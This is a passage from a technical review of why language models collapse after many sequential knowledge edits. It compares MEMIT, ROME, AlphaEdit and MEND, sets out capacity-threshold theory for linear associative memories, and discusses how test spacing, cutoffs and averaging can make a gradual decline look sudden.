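Accuracy falls from 93% to 7% in 500 edits with exponential growth, but over about 1,700 edits with linear growth, because g then moves more slowly through the whole range of tipping points.

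The exponential curve lacks a gradual phase, though, because it predicts almost no loss in the first 500 edits. That resembles GPT-J edited with MEMIT, which mostly kept its GLUE scores until it collapsed, but not GPT2-XL edited with MEMIT, which lost the ability to recognize paraphrases much earlier. Interference could explain that early decline.

Rough figures for GPT-J are compatible with this model. Zhang and colleagues found that the norm of one edited layer rose 53-fold over 2,000 MEMIT edits. At a constant exponential rate, it would have grown 16-fold by 1,400 edits and 24-fold by 1,600. Different groups saw GPT-J collapse at these two points. If the outputs grew as fast as the norm, the edited layers would have supplied 46% of the sum at the first point and 56% at the second. But the starting share of 5% is an assumption, and the collapse itself may have inflated the norm measured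 at 2,000 edits. Linear growth to the same norm would also put the share above 60% by 1,400 edits.

Mingda Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3's hidden representations after 100 and 500 MEMIT edits. The representations had drifted much further from their original positions after 500 edits than after 100, and the edit score had collapsed by the 400-edit checkpoint. This fits accelerating growth, but two measurements are too few to distinguish it from a sudden jump.

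Even linear growth could cause a sudden failure if a later layer responded abruptly. Attention could plausibly respond this way because it converts differences between scores into weights with an exponential function. With two tokens, moving the difference from −4 to 4 raises the weight on one of them from 2% to 98%. If the amplified signal that Holmov and colleagues traced to later attention modules grew steadily, those modules might shift their attention to different tokens within relatively few edits, and every layer above them would then receive unfamiliar input. Nobody has measured whether this happens at the point of collapse.

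The share model poorly predicts the effect of AlphaEdit, which seriously damaged Llama 3 even though the edited matrices only doubled in norm. Under the share model, outputs of twice the length would have made up about 10% of the sum, and practically no answers would have changed.

### Whether the matrix runs out of room

A rival explanation for a sudden break is that a matrix can hold only a limited number of facts. Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that such a limit exists and is sharp. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a d × d matrix that stores n pairs of random keys and values. The matrix retrieves a pair correctly if its output for the key matches the right value better than any of the other n − 1. They prove that, for large d, some matrix can retrieve all n pairs correctly if d²/(n log n) is above 2, and that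 no matrix can if it is below 2.

If the right value scores about 1, each wrong value has a random score with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. Retrieval fails when this largest score reaches 1, which gives the formula d² = 2n log n.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold in a different way, by applying methods from statistical physics to a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of competing values. In their simulations, recall went from perfect to having many errors over a fairly narrow range of n. The change was less sharp than the theory predicts for infinitely large matrices, and it came at a somewhat larger n.

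For d = 4,096, the length of Llama 3's hidden state, the formula allows about 630,000 pairs. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture for matrices of finite size raises this to about 860,000. Other versions of the calculation give lower figures that are still far above the number of edits at which models collapse:

| Condition, for d = 4,096 | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Best possible matrix | 630,000 |
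| Best possible matrix with a quarter of the full rank | 400,000 |
| Sum of one outer product per pair | 170,000 |
| MEMIT collapse on Llama 3, observed | 400 to 2,000 |

The quarter-rank figure uses Giorlandino and colleagues' threshold for matrices of lower rank, which is relevant because a series of single-fact edits changes the matrix by a sum of rank-one updates. The outer-product rule is cruder than any current editor, since it adds value times key for every pair without correcting for overlap. Even so, Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when d²/(n log n) is above 8.

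These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The theory assumes random, independent keys and values, while real keys overlap in systematic ways. It also assumes an empty matrix, while a trained model already stores an unknown number of facts. On the other hand, Llama 3's edited matrices are 4,096 by 14,336, which gives each one three and a half times as many entries as the square matrix in the calculation, and MEMIT spreads each fact over several of them.

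In the batch-editing results, the same Llama 3 matrices took in 10,000 facts in a single update and still worked. This is strong evidence against the explanation that a trained model is already so close to its capacity that a few thousand additions exceed it. Also, most CounterFact edits replace an old answer instead of adding a fact about a new subject.

An overfull memory would also fail less severely than edited models do. Barnfield and colleagues show that beyond the threshold, the right value can still rank near the top. By their formula, a matrix with d = 4,096 could hold about two million pairs and still place the right value among the best-matching 1% for nearly all keys. But a collapsed model's output is often almost unrelated to the prompt.

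### Editors that break at different times

The point of failure varies so much between editors that it cannot be a property of the model alone. Ren and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with zsRE facts and let the model write its own answers. These are the fractions of edits that still worked after sequences of different lengths:

| Edits | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
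| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Full dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

MEMIT plateaued and then collapsed, as expected. AlphaEdit declined slowly and had not collapsed by the end of the dataset, although it might have in a longer run.

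Its resistance depended on how strongly the size of each update was penalized. In a separate test on the same model and dataset, Ren and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 1 to 10. Success on single edits fell from 86.6% to 65.0%, but success after the whole sequence rose from 37.2% to 66.7%, about the same as for single edits. This supports the idea that the size of updates controls the onset, at least in this model. On Llama 2 and Mistral, sequential success stayed at or close to zero with both coefficients.

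*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to each of four models, in batches of 100, and tested general ability after every 1,000. The models remained stable through the first 3,000 edits, where the original AlphaEdit experiments had stopped. After 5,000 to 7,000 edits, several of Llama 3 8B's scores began to decline steadily. MMLU fell the most, from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, without an abrupt break.

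A steady decline can still end in complete failure. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (how often a chosen answer is correct) and recall (how often the model chooses that answer when it is correct). If a model chose the same letter for every multiple-choice question, its F1 would be 0.4 for that letter and zero for the other three, an average of 0.1. An MMLU score near 0.1 could therefore mean that the model's answers no longer depended on the questions.

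The same edited model's scores followed a different pattern on other tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3 scored above 0.8 at first, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar, was also stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Suresh and Hariharan call the decline "gradual" in one place and "steep" in another, and each word fits some of their curves. Since the weights were the same, the difference must come from the tasks or from how the tests score them.

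Their edit scores are more puzzling. This table gives efficacy on CounterFact:

| AlphaEdit edits | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 97.8 |

At face value, the results show that all four models collapsed by 5,000 edits and that GPT-J then recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared decline could come from AlphaEdit using up its null space, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

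An error in the 5,000-edit measurements seems more likely, at least for GPT-J. *BetaEdit* reports that 95.9% of AlphaEdit's edits to GPT-J still produced the intended answer as the top prediction after 5,000 edits. Mingda Liu and colleagues did not see GPT-J collapse under AlphaEdit until 17,000 edits. If the null space were filling up, GPT-J should last longer than GPT2-XL, since its keys have 16,384 coordinates instead of 6,400. For Llama 3, the 10,000-edit score is close to the 72.7 that Gupta and colleagues obtained. But they got 88.6 for GPT2-XL, so the later measurements do not all agree. The edit scores are weak evidence for a break at 5,000 edits, though the sharp drops on BoolQ and XSTest still need to be explained.

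### How testing can make a decline look sudden

Widely spaced tests could account for some of the apparent suddenness. Ren and colleagues' MEMIT scores fall from 0.71 at 500 edits to zero at 1,000, and the model could have lost those points evenly or all at once. Still, the decline must have sped up, because the score fell by only 0.08 in the first 500 edits, and the average rate of loss in the next 500 was about nine times as high.

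A cutoff can also make a gradual decline look sudden. Mingda Liu and colleagues use a cutoff of 60, and a score first recorded below it may have crossed it at any time since the previous checkpoint. The cutoff also groups different outcomes together. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit counts as collapsed from 4,000 edits onward, but its efficacy was still well above chance at the end of the full run, while MEMIT's was at chance.

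Tests that require a long chain of correct steps exaggerate small changes in accuracy per step. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and a mistake in any one ruins it, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives the right answer 90% of the time. At 99.9% the figure is 37%, and at 99% it is 0.004%. Real solutions can contain some mistakes and still reach the right answer, but this effect could account for part of the drop in mathematics scores between 10 and 100 ROME edits. It explains less of ROME's failure on zsRE, where the answers are only a few words long.

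Averaging across models can make sudden failures look gradual. To score sequences of 10 edits, Ren and colleagues split 100 facts into ten groups, edited a fresh model with each group and averaged the results. If they did the same for sequences of 20, ROME's score of 0.43 is an average over five models, some of which might have been nearly intact and the others already ruined.

The most reliable evidence therefore comes from measuring a single model frequently, using continuous quantities rather than pass/fail scores. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli measured the distance from the original weights, and Bingqing Liu and colleagues recorded the norm. Both quantities jumped as models edited with versions of MEMIT failed. A scoring rule could not have produced either jump, so at least some collapses really are sudden. But neither the smooth growth in the share model nor a steady accumulation of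 interference would make the weights jump.
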